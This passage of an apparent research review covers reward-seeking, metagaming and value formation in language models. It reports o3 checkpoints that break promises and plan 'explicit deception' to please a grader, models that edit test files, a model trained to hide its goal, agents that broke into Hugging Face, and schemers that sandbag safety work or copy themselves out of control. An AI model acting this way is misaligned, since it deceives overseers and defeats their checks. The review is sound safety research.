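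The method worked less well with the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader over the users in three other tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the new training weakened that preference without fully reversing it. A change between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than a single measurement. The documents about one authority might also be more convincing than those about another. That would distort a single measurement but wouldn't explain a change between versions trained on the same documents.

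Each figure comes from one fine-tuned copy per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times with reshuffled documents, using a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the share of comprehensions varied by only 4 to 6 points. One weakness of the check is that a small amount of imitation training may produce a shallower preference than a long run of reinforcement learning.

### From early to late in o3's training

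The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run used in making OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. They gave these copies 14 coding tests. Ten of the tests included a temptation, such as a chance to disable a monitor, but they looked only at the style of the code.

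On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three rivals. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at 1.000 in each case. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. It was clear against every rival on the short Python problems, but when the coding task came with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader's gap over users had grown was only 0.17.

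Better memory might explain part of the increase, because the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the claims from the documents more often. The small changes between the other authorities can't rule this out, since remembering their preferences better would make no difference to a model that had no preference about which of them it followed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival, but in the ten tests with a temptation this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

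### Keeping or breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because the choice of quotation marks matters little. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed their positions. The model then had to complete a coding job that required a restricted tool, but a supervisor would grant access only if the model promised never to use that tool.

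| What guides the model | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Breaks its promise | Breaks its promise |
| Keeping its word | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise |
| The leadership's wishes | Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise |
| The grader's wishes | Breaks its promise | Keeps its promise |
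| **Early o3 checkpoint (measured)** | Breaks it 40% of the time | Breaks it 24% of the time |
| **Late o3 checkpoint (measured)** | Breaks it 87% of the time | Breaks it 9% of the time |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a model guided by the grader. Swapping the preferences multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. A strong wish to finish tasks can't explain this, because breaking the promise finished the task in both conditions. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and called its plan "explicit deception". In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, swapping the preferences again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and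 a large effect on the late one.

Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, for a reason unrelated to the grader. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model think about honesty more. The figures of 40% and 24% therefore don't show how often the original checkpoint broke its promise, although the difference between them still reflects the swapped preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before when it believed the grader wanted completion, which would make sense if it had already assumed that completion was what counted.

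### Training a model to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks. An automatic grader rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the share of comprehensions for these models and the original models, and averaged the gap over the grader's three rivals.

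| Model | Gap in favour of the grader, original | Gap after reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These numbers agree with the Redwood researchers' earlier impression that training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model replaced its loops with comprehensions when the grader's preferences changed, so the training seems to have taught something more general. These figures are for the short Python problems. The gap generally grew in other tests too, but not for Kimi K2.5 on the task with the promise.

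A model's attention to the grader seems able to increase without frequent cheating. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking during the part of o3's training in which this attention increased. Giving a model permission to cheat, as in inoculation prompting, might weaken the effect of cheating on its interest in the grader, but Højmark and colleagues did not test a model trained this way.

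### Signs in words and inside the network

The increase in o3's written reasoning about graders was known before the contrastive experiments. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's story. During capabilities training, the share of alignment-test answers in which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tasks. Broader metagaming also became more common in tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because the increase also occurred in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

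Thinking about a grader doesn't always change what a model does. In a survey about its desire for power, the model considered more possible scoring rules as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found none of the villainous characters that appear in emergent misalignment, even when the model was preoccupied with scoring.

Safety training came after this run. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the o3 it released, and the results differed greatly between tests.

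| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| A test where a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The third test looks like a success, but the model may have merely stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring rather than learned to behave well for good reasons. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened. Reasoning about scoring seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

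Researchers can also look for thoughts about grading in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarize several such results from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned it. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic regards the model's written speculation about graders as a sign that it may favour the appearance of success over actual success.

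Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's network represented tasks that were easy to exploit differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor gives, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. But a representation of the grader could help a model understand its task even if the model isn't pursuing the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore treat Anthropic's results as evidence of awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their study.

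### A model taught what reward models like

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already shown in 2025 that documents about graders can change what a model does. They taught a language model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, for example recipes containing chocolate. Højmark and colleagues cite this as a closely related case in which a model trained on synthetic documents behaved in line with its new beliefs. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its aim, then had four teams try to discover it.

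Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public copy of this model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* they report that the copy had internalized the aim of exploiting such biases, and that it did not reveal this aim to testers who could only talk to it. Access to the network makes detection easier. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a network gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. On the public copy, this comparison turned up words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish text it turned up colours, matching one of the false claims, that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word.

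This model shows that a network can adopt the aim of pleasing reward models and conceal it, but the researchers deliberately gave it that aim, so it doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would. The o3 results are more relevant to that question, since OpenAI wasn't trying to make o3 follow its grader.

### What Turner's reply leaves standing

Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce agents that mainly want reward, and people later asked him whether reward hacking had proved him wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviors. A model that writes the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well. A model that overwrites its stored score, or searches for whatever input its reward model rates highest, is pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner thinks nearly everything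 researchers have observed resembles the first behavior, and he points out that the model in Denison and colleagues' experiments rewrote its reward code in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also warns against taking a model's words at face value. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems.

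The contrastive experiments avoid this problem with words because they measure what a model does when its beliefs change. They also show more than a collection of tricks, since the late o3 checkpoint changed its coding style, and even its honesty, to suit the grader. But they don't meet the standard Turner has set for refuting his view. A model would have to choose as a reward optimizer does more than 70% of the time in varied settings, develop this preference through ordinary reinforcement learning, and try to influence the reward signal itself. The late checkpoint broke its promise by finishing the task, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. It also didn't tamper with the grader.

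A simpler experiment comes closer to that choice. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model has to give a number, and the prompt contains a hint that a scorer will reward a different answer from the one the instructions ask for. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It could follow the hint even when the researchers wrote it in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint when they told it that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

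Here the model gave up what its instructions asked for in order to score better. However, it may have believed that the hint revealed the real task, and it didn't try to change how the scorer worked. Other evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the testing organisation METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

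These data are therefore consistent with Turner's claim that models don't primarily want the reward signal. But they contradict a weaker conclusion that readers might draw from his argument, that training leaves models indifferent to how they are scored. It matters little to someone relying on a model's promise whether the model wants the reward number stored in memory or only the grader's approval.

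### Habits, plans and hidden purposes

Some of what looks like reward-seeking may be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It gives the example of a coding assistant that agrees that a user dislikes a certain behaviour and then carries on with it. An assistant flexibly trying to satisfy the user, or even to satisfy a judge imagining the user's reaction, should stop, while one that had only acquired a habit in training would continue.

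The contrastive experiments can distinguish a fixed habit from flexible pursuit of the grader's approval, because a fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model's belief about the grader reversed. By this standard, the late o3 checkpoint was pursuing approval flexibly, at least in short tasks that looked like tests. Schoen cited the study against the complaint, and the complaint's author replied that he already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. He claimed that their behaviour depends on the setting, and that much of the bad behaviour in everyday use is reflexive. The experiments don't rule this out, since they didn't measure long projects with real users.

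A model that flexibly pursues the grader might want approval as an end, or it might want approval so that developers don't change it and it can pursue something else later. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers both, and their measurements can't distinguish them. The difference matters once the grader loses its power, because a model that wanted approval only as protection would have no reason to keep earning it.

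In the discussion of the toy environment, one reader argued that such open cheating suggests the model wants reward now, since a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers who had studied o3 replied that the late checkpoint had never had safety training, so it had little reason to expect that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. He doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough. The usual way to find out would be to test its honesty in situations where seeking immediate reward and pursuing a long-term aim call for different actions. But almost any question about reward made the checkpoint speculate at length about what its testers wanted it to think, so its answers could support nearly any interpretation.

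## How far does the comparison between humans and machines hold?

A child whose parents praise her for telling the truth might learn only to say what pleases them, but many such children grow up to care about honesty. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted. Researchers look to humans for clues about what training will do to a machine because humans are the only intelligent learners known to acquire values that other humans can live with. But researchers disagree about what produces those values in people, so they also disagree about whether a machine would develop them.

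### Values as shards

Turner and Quintin Pope find the comparison encouraging. In 2022 they proposed that a person's values are influences on her decisions, built up by past rewards and each active only in certain situations. They call these influences shards. In an interview with Pope, the host of AXRP described shard theory as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, training should be compared to childhood rather than to evolution.

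*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as its example. A person sees her friend smile, and her brain's reward circuits respond. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet him or tell a joke. The next time he is nearby, those thoughts come more easily and incline her to spend time with him again, an influence the summary calls her "friendship-shard".

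The brain can't identify exactly which thoughts deserve credit for a reward. According to David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, it might strengthen whatever was new in the thirty seconds before the reward. When a baby gets hold of a lollipop, the brain would strengthen the recognition of a red disc, the reaching, and perhaps the crying that made someone bring the lollipop closer. It would also strengthen some random twitches, but these don't reliably lead to more lollipops, so they never become more than tics.

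Udell predicts that simple machines trained by reinforcement learning will likewise come to value many things that tended to accompany reward. In a more capable agent, these values would limit one another. As an example, he imagines a student who turns down the best law school that accepted her because she thinks it would encourage a selfishness she dislikes in herself. Udell finds this hopeful for safety because, if a machine acquired some humane values among many odd ones, the humane values would keep some influence as it became more capable. Even partial success in training would therefore be very valuable.

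The agent that hoarded keys it didn't need valued something that had only accompanied reward. This fits shard theory, but it fits equally well with a rival theory, that an agent ends up with a single accidental goal. Shard theory doesn't yet predict which of the many things that accompany a reward an agent will value, or how strongly. Udell calls such predictions the aim of the research, but thought the research would probably fail. Readers of Pope and Turner's essay asked how to define a shard mathematically and how many neurons make one up. Without answers to such questions, one can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by supposing that a shard caused it.

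Udell also admits that the theory can't easily explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes. An adult may realize years later that she treated someone badly and change her ways without any new punishment. *Shard theory is it true for humans* makes the related objection that the theory emphasizes context, much as conditioning does, but neglects top-down influences, which can make what people learn less dependent on the situation. For instance, someone who becomes convinced that animals matter may change what she eats at home and on holiday at the same time.

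Pope and Turner also think that genes supply only crude reward circuits and that people learn the rest. Critics objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical ability seems heritable too, although genes probably don't encode mathematics, and that genes could affect how well certain brain regions learn. His reply reconciles heritability with shard theory but doesn't settle how closely genes guide what people come to value. The more closely they do, the less likely a machine is to develop similar values from reinforcement alone.

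### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks people's kindness depends on particular innate rewards. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes a human reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, among dozens of other things. He believes two of these rewards explain much of people's moral behaviour. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how they might work and whether programmers should copy them.

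Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good, or the displeasure of thinking that a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend's feelings are about oneself. A man who sees his friend laughing at a film gets Sympathy Reward. If the friend is laughing at the man's joke and thinks him funny, the man also gets Approval Reward. Byrnes believes that the same circuits work in reverse for enemies, so that people enjoy seeing them suffer and want to provoke them. He would leave these reversed responses out of a machine.

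Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful machine. If the machine wanted only to make people feel good, it might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this, because most people would hate a machine that did that. Approval Reward also affects people when no one is watching. Someone who has often enjoyed the approval of people he admires can enjoy imagining it, and in time he takes pride in being the sort of person they would admire. People even care how they would look to a cartoon character. Byrnes finds this example encouraging, because nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by manipulating it.

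People take pride in very different traits, and Byrnes describes two ways this can happen. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. When he talks about wine, his friends think well of him, and he finds this rewarding. Later, just imagining their approval is rewarding. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets other enthusiasts, their interest excites him and he comes to admire them. He then takes pride in his own knowledge because the people he now admires would approve of it.

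The two routes would have different results in a machine. Suppose a machine wants Hugh's approval. Hugh will show approval every time he approves, but honesty won't always be the reason. The machine is therefore more likely to learn to seem honest than to be honest. Byrnes puts more hope in the desire-first route. He suspects that his own scruples about honesty grew out of a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things. A machine built to dislike confusion in the same way and to care what people thought of it might come to take pride in explaining things truthfully.

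Byrnes isn't sure how the desire-first route works. He suspects it involves a second mechanism besides the admiration for fellow enthusiasts. He once thought this mechanism might depend on the mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, which a very intelligent machine would soon correct. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between different thoughts, which could persist in a machine with no false beliefs.

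### Why a machine might turn out ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that a superintelligent AI will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He means a future brain-like machine, whose desires he expects to come to match its reward function. Unless that function gave weight to people's feelings or opinions, people would matter to the machine only as tools or obstacles. More learning wouldn't solve the problem, because the reward function is written by programmers rather than learned.

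An imaginary optimist in the essay objects that neither people nor language models behave like this. Byrnes answers that people have an unusual reward function, which nobody yet knows how to write for a machine. He attributes much of language models' good behaviour to what they learned from human text, and expects this influence to fade if a system spends the equivalent of centuries learning from whatever succeeds. The growing attention to the grader during o3's training is some evidence for his prediction, but one training run can't show where such a process would end. Turner would also question the first step of Byrnes's argument, since he doesn't think reward automatically becomes what an agent wants.

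Byrnes has several doubts about copying human drives. Programmers would have to make a machine care about the right beings, and people often fail at this, ignoring the suffering of enemies or worrying about the feelings of a teddy bear. If Sympathy Reward were too strong, the machine would sacrifice everything else to people's pleasure, and if it were too weak, it would have no effect. He expects a workable range between these extremes but doesn't know where it lies. No one has a complete account of human emotions to build into the machine, either. He also warns that the drives that produce kindness in someone with a human body and upbringing might not produce it in a machine.

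Byrnes struggles most with whether decency depends on the risk of getting caught, which he explores through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, but a superintelligent machine could find lies that nobody would ever detect. The optimist replies that Byrnes also worries about lies that nobody would mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public, so he cares about honesty itself. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the motives behind them develop in the right way.

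### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar question in a chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. They discussed a child whose parents punish her for stealing. She might learn not to steal, or she might learn only not to get caught. Most children learn at least some real aversion to stealing, so Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't.

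Yudkowsky argues that children inherit the parts that make up their morality. He compares this with animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs a built-in sensor and a built-in response, because the cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur. This makes it more complex than an animal whose fur is always thick. In his view, punishment and praise likewise trigger a development for which children are already equipped. An AI that received the same treatment would not acquire the same conscience, just as a species without the right genes would not grow a winter coat.

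Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A young child may consider both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", but he is so bad at judging when he'll get caught that only the first rule works. Suppose a cookie is worth 1 to him and a punishment −5. At five, he gets caught 80% of the time even when he thinks he is alone, so stealing is worth 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 on average, and he stops. At fifteen, he would get caught only 10% of the time and gain 0.5 on average, but he no longer tries, so he never finds out. If this is how children learn not to steal, a machine might learn it the same way, without a special mechanism.

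Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn in this way never to press a harmless red button, but not that such learning explains morality. He pointed out that people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, which psychologists commonly take as a sign of innate cheat detection. He also cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human being. That failure shows that upbringing can't instill just any values, but it doesn't show that learning not to steal requires a specialized innate mechanism. Yudkowsky acknowledged that children test what they can get away with, and he did not claim to know how genes build empathy.

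Yudkowsky gave a reason why evolution might have produced empathy when training wouldn't. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he guesses that only about 7.5 megabytes determine how the brain is wired. With so little code, evolution had to reuse existing abilities. People could already predict others by imagining themselves in their place, so a small addition was enough to make them feel what they imagined, as when someone winces at seeing a rock fall on another person's foot. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts a vast number of connections directly and doesn't have to reuse abilities in this way. A network could therefore learn to predict pain without minding it. This is a reason to doubt that training will repeat the human route to empathy, though there may be other routes. When Alexander asked why engineers couldn't copy the human design, as Byrnes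 hopes to, Yudkowsky said that nothing like current training methods could do it.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this machinery people inherit. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated system for learning the rules around us, following them and punishing those who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit mechanisms specialized for rules and proposes a larger role for culture. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have long served as rewards and punishments that pass norms on. If Heyes is right, people inherit fewer of the parts on Yudkowsky's list than he thinks. But approval can teach a child only if she finds it rewarding, and people may well have evolved to find it so.

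### Does a safe machine need human-like motives?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a broader version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes it, current methods will give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world these AIs would like most would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could create it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that this is enough to establish the conclusion.

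Carlsmith first questions how strange AIs will be. Evolution couldn't make people care about genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, so later training is more likely to attach its motives to them, though a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also notes that when models misbehaved, it was mostly for reasons people could follow, such as finishing a task. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that this is only partly reassuring. The agents apparently wanted to understand their scorer, a motive that is easy to follow, but they still broke into another company's systems.

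Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI's motives need to be exactly right only if people let it shape the whole future. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have stranger motives. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that called for the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might still be honest in every situation that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases. Similarly, a program can recognize cats reliably without seeing them as people do. Small errors in its concept of a cat might produce something bizarre if it searched for the most cat-like image possible, but they matter less when it sorts ordinary pictures. Carlsmith likewise wants honesty to be a test that an action must pass rather than a quantity to maximize.

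The comparison with cats is weakest for an AI that also has ambitious goals. A cat classifier gains nothing from finding a picture that fools it, but an AI that has to make money while obeying the law can profit from any loophole in its idea of the law. Carlsmith points out that this problem would arise with human-like motives too. He concedes that an AI might behave well in tests only to hide what it wants, and that strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He would rely on such AIs only up to an intermediate level of ability, limit their chances to do harm, and use their work to find better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, though even then he calls the prospect extremely scary.

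If Carlsmith is right, a machine could be safe without learning values the way a child does. But we might still hope that rewarding a language model for good conduct will make it value good conduct, as often happens with children. Five differences between children and language models determine how far this hope is justified.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Dozens of innate rewards, some of which change at puberty | Scores from graders and reward models that developers choose |
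| Before reinforcement | Innate circuits, but little learned knowledge | A network that has learned a great deal from human text |
| Learning in use | Rewards go on changing people all their lives | Weights often stay fixed after release |
| Knowledge of training | People foresee some effects of their experiences | Models have read about how developers train and test them |
| Correction by others | Parents at first, later people of similar power | Developers, who can retrain or switch off a model |

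People and models are rewarded differently, which weakens the inference from children to models. If Byrnes is right, people get some of their rewards just from thinking about others, even when nobody can see what they do. A model's score depends on what it produces, and adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't change this. Defenders of shard theory reply that developers can choose exactly what to reward, while parents have to work with whatever their child already finds rewarding. This is an advantage only where developers can tell good conduct from a convincing imitation.

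A language model knows a lot before reinforcement learning begins, which partly supports the comparison with humans and partly weakens it. A reward for honesty can strengthen a concept of honesty that the model already has, and people probably also acquire many of their values through language. But Alexander's explanation of how a child settles on "never steal" works only if the child is too naive to steal successfully. A language model starts reinforcement learning with much of what a fifteen-year-old knows about getting caught, so on his account it is less likely to settle on that rule.

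Rewards no longer change the network of a model with fixed weights, so we can learn little about it from most human examples of values that change in adult life, such as those of a soldier or a drug user. The comparison would be closer if developers let models keep learning from rewards after release, but it would not be more reassuring. A person's innate rewards act on her every day, whereas pretraining gives a model only its starting point. An adult who begins to treat people badly still feels their disapproval, but a model would have no such reward to correct it unless its developers supplied one.

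Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good values when a model knows it is being trained. A small child who shares her toys probably isn't doing so because she has worked out how her parents plan to shape her character, but a model can behave well because it knows it is in training. This knowledge also makes models more like adults in one respect. The law student protected her values by avoiding a school that would have changed them, and a model that understood its training might want to protect its values too. It usually can't refuse to be trained, but it might give the answers it expected would leave its values unchanged.

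For now, developers have more power over a model than parents have over a child, which helps them correct bad habits. The human evidence is less useful for machines that people could no longer correct, because most people live among others who can catch and shame them, and some behave much worse when nobody can. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's power was never absolute, and he presumably had the usual human drives and grew up among people who could correct him.

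## What can be predicted about an AI's motivations from its training?

Human values are only a rough guide to an AI's motivations, so some researchers try to predict those motivations from its training. Training strengthens whatever produced rewarded behaviour, so one can ask how much reward a given motivation would have earned. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research turn this question into a general method. They present it mostly as a new arrangement of existing ideas, including Turner's account of reward and the view he opposes.

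### From behaviour to motivation

Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation for some result X as a tendency to choose actions that the AI believes will lead to X. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts. A motivation's influence is how much the AI's actions would change if someone removed the motivation from the network. Training selects a motivation when it increases this influence.

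One example is an AI that writes programs and is rewarded for passing tests and scoring well with a reward model. Passing more tests raises the reward, and a higher reward strengthens the motivations that led to the program. Those motivations then have more influence after the AI's release, when its actions can have lasting effects. To assess whether training would strengthen a particular motivation, one can pick a result in this chain and ask whether an AI that wanted it would behave in training in ways that strengthen that want.

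An AI's motivations after training can depend on what it is able to do. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, it will do so, and training won't strengthen its interest in the file. If it can't edit the file, its best plan is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen that interest.

An AI with the motivations its developers want will often earn slightly less than the maximum reward. For example, an AI that only wants to write correct programs will fail a test that demands a wrong answer, which an AI that wants to pass every test would pass. Mallen and Shlegeris think this makes the intended motivations less likely but doesn't rule them out, since training rarely pushes a model to the highest possible reward.

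### Three ways to earn the same reward

An AI could have any of three very different kinds of motivation and score about as well as possible in this example. The first is a desire for reward or for something close to it on the chain. Mallen calls AIs with this desire fitness-seekers, and distinguishes several kinds in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high reward for the whole task. Another wants a high return for each action, counting only the rewards that come after it. These two behave alike if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. A third, the influence-seeker, wants its own way of thinking to shape what the AI does after release, even if that means getting less reward now.

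The second kind of AI, a schemer, wants something it can get only later, such as long-term power. It earns reward in training because developers would otherwise change it or decline to release it. Its goal need not be selfish or the same in every situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that occasionally schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others. Schemers may also earn less than the maximum reward, because they might deliberately do poor work on safety research or try to copy themselves out of the developers' control.

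The third possibility is a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward. An AI might like passing tests when it writes code and agreeing with the user when it chats, without any interest in reward itself. The agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin had one simple motivation like this. A patchwork does badly when a new task requires a motivation it lacks. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motivation for each may be enough.

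### A small difference, repeated

An invented example shows what selection can and can't decide. Suppose that seeking reward starts with a 4% share of the influence on an AI's behaviour, scheming with 1%, and a patchwork with 95%. At every step, one multiplies each share by

exp(learning rate × reward)

and then rescales the three shares so that they add up to 100%. Let the learning rate be 0.1. If all three motivations earn a reward of 1, each share grows by the same factor of about 1.105, and the rescaling cancels the growth. The shares are still 4%, 1% and 95% after a million steps.

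Now suppose the patchwork earns only 0.98, because it misses an occasional chance to please the grader.

| Steps | Seeking reward | Scheming | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |

A difference of 0.02 points has nearly eliminated the patchwork. Reward-seeking still has four times the share of scheming, as it did at the start, because both received the same reward. The final share of any motivation is proportional to its starting share times exp(learning rate × total reward). Bayes' rule has the same form, with the starting shares as prior probabilities and the rewards as evidence, a comparison Mallen and Shlegeris also make.

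The earlier two-option policy, with the same difference in reward, needed about 27,000 tries to go from 1% to 50%. This calculation would take about 2,300 steps, because it updates every motivation at every step, while the policy learned only from what it tried. Real training is more like the policy in this respect. The result of training can also depend on the order of events. For example, an AI that developers catch cheating early on may never try a subtler version of the cheat that would have earned more. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their method would help little if such accidents largely determine the result.

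### What breaks the tie

When several motivations earn about the same reward, which one prevails depends on how strong each was at the start and on anything else that favours one of them. Simplicity could favour seeking reward or scheming, since a single goal that covers every task may take up less of the network than a long list of habits. Speed could favour a patchwork of habits, because a habit requires less reasoning than a plan.

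Scheming takes an extra step of reasoning, from the long-term goal to the reward. If the AI never has to do anything in training except earn reward, the part of the network that represents the long-term goal might gradually disappear, leaving an AI that only wants reward. But many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, and some people think this makes scheming likely. One reader objected in the comments that counting goals proves nothing without some idea of which goals a network tends to learn. The illustration supports this objection, since a thousand goals add up to 1% if each has a starting share of 0.001%, but to nothing if none of them has any share.

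Pretraining makes some motivations more likely than others before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic describes a language model as something like an author who can produce a huge range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to as one of them. A motivation that fits a familiar character therefore starts out more likely than one that fits none. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

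A motivation can also win because it improves faster than its rivals. A toy model from 2026 describes this as a race. On a given task, a model thinks about how to get reward with probability p and otherwise just does the task, so its average reward is

p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂

where R₁ is the average reward when it thinks about reward and R₂ the average when it doesn't. Training raises p as long as R₁ is greater than R₂. But practice also improves R₂, and once the model has learned to do the task well without thinking about reward, p has no reason to rise further.

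The number of different tasks can determine whether thinking about reward becomes common. Suppose it earns an extra 0.2 points on every task until the model has practised that task 100 times, and nothing extra after that. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the illustration, the odds of thinking about reward multiply by exp(0.02) at each try, or by about 7.4 over 100 tries. Suppose also that the habit of thinking about reward carries over fully from one task to another, but the skills for each task don't. If p, the probability of thinking about reward, starts at 0.1%, it reaches about 0.7% after one task, 29% after three and 75% after four. If it starts at 0.001%, it passes 50% after six tasks.

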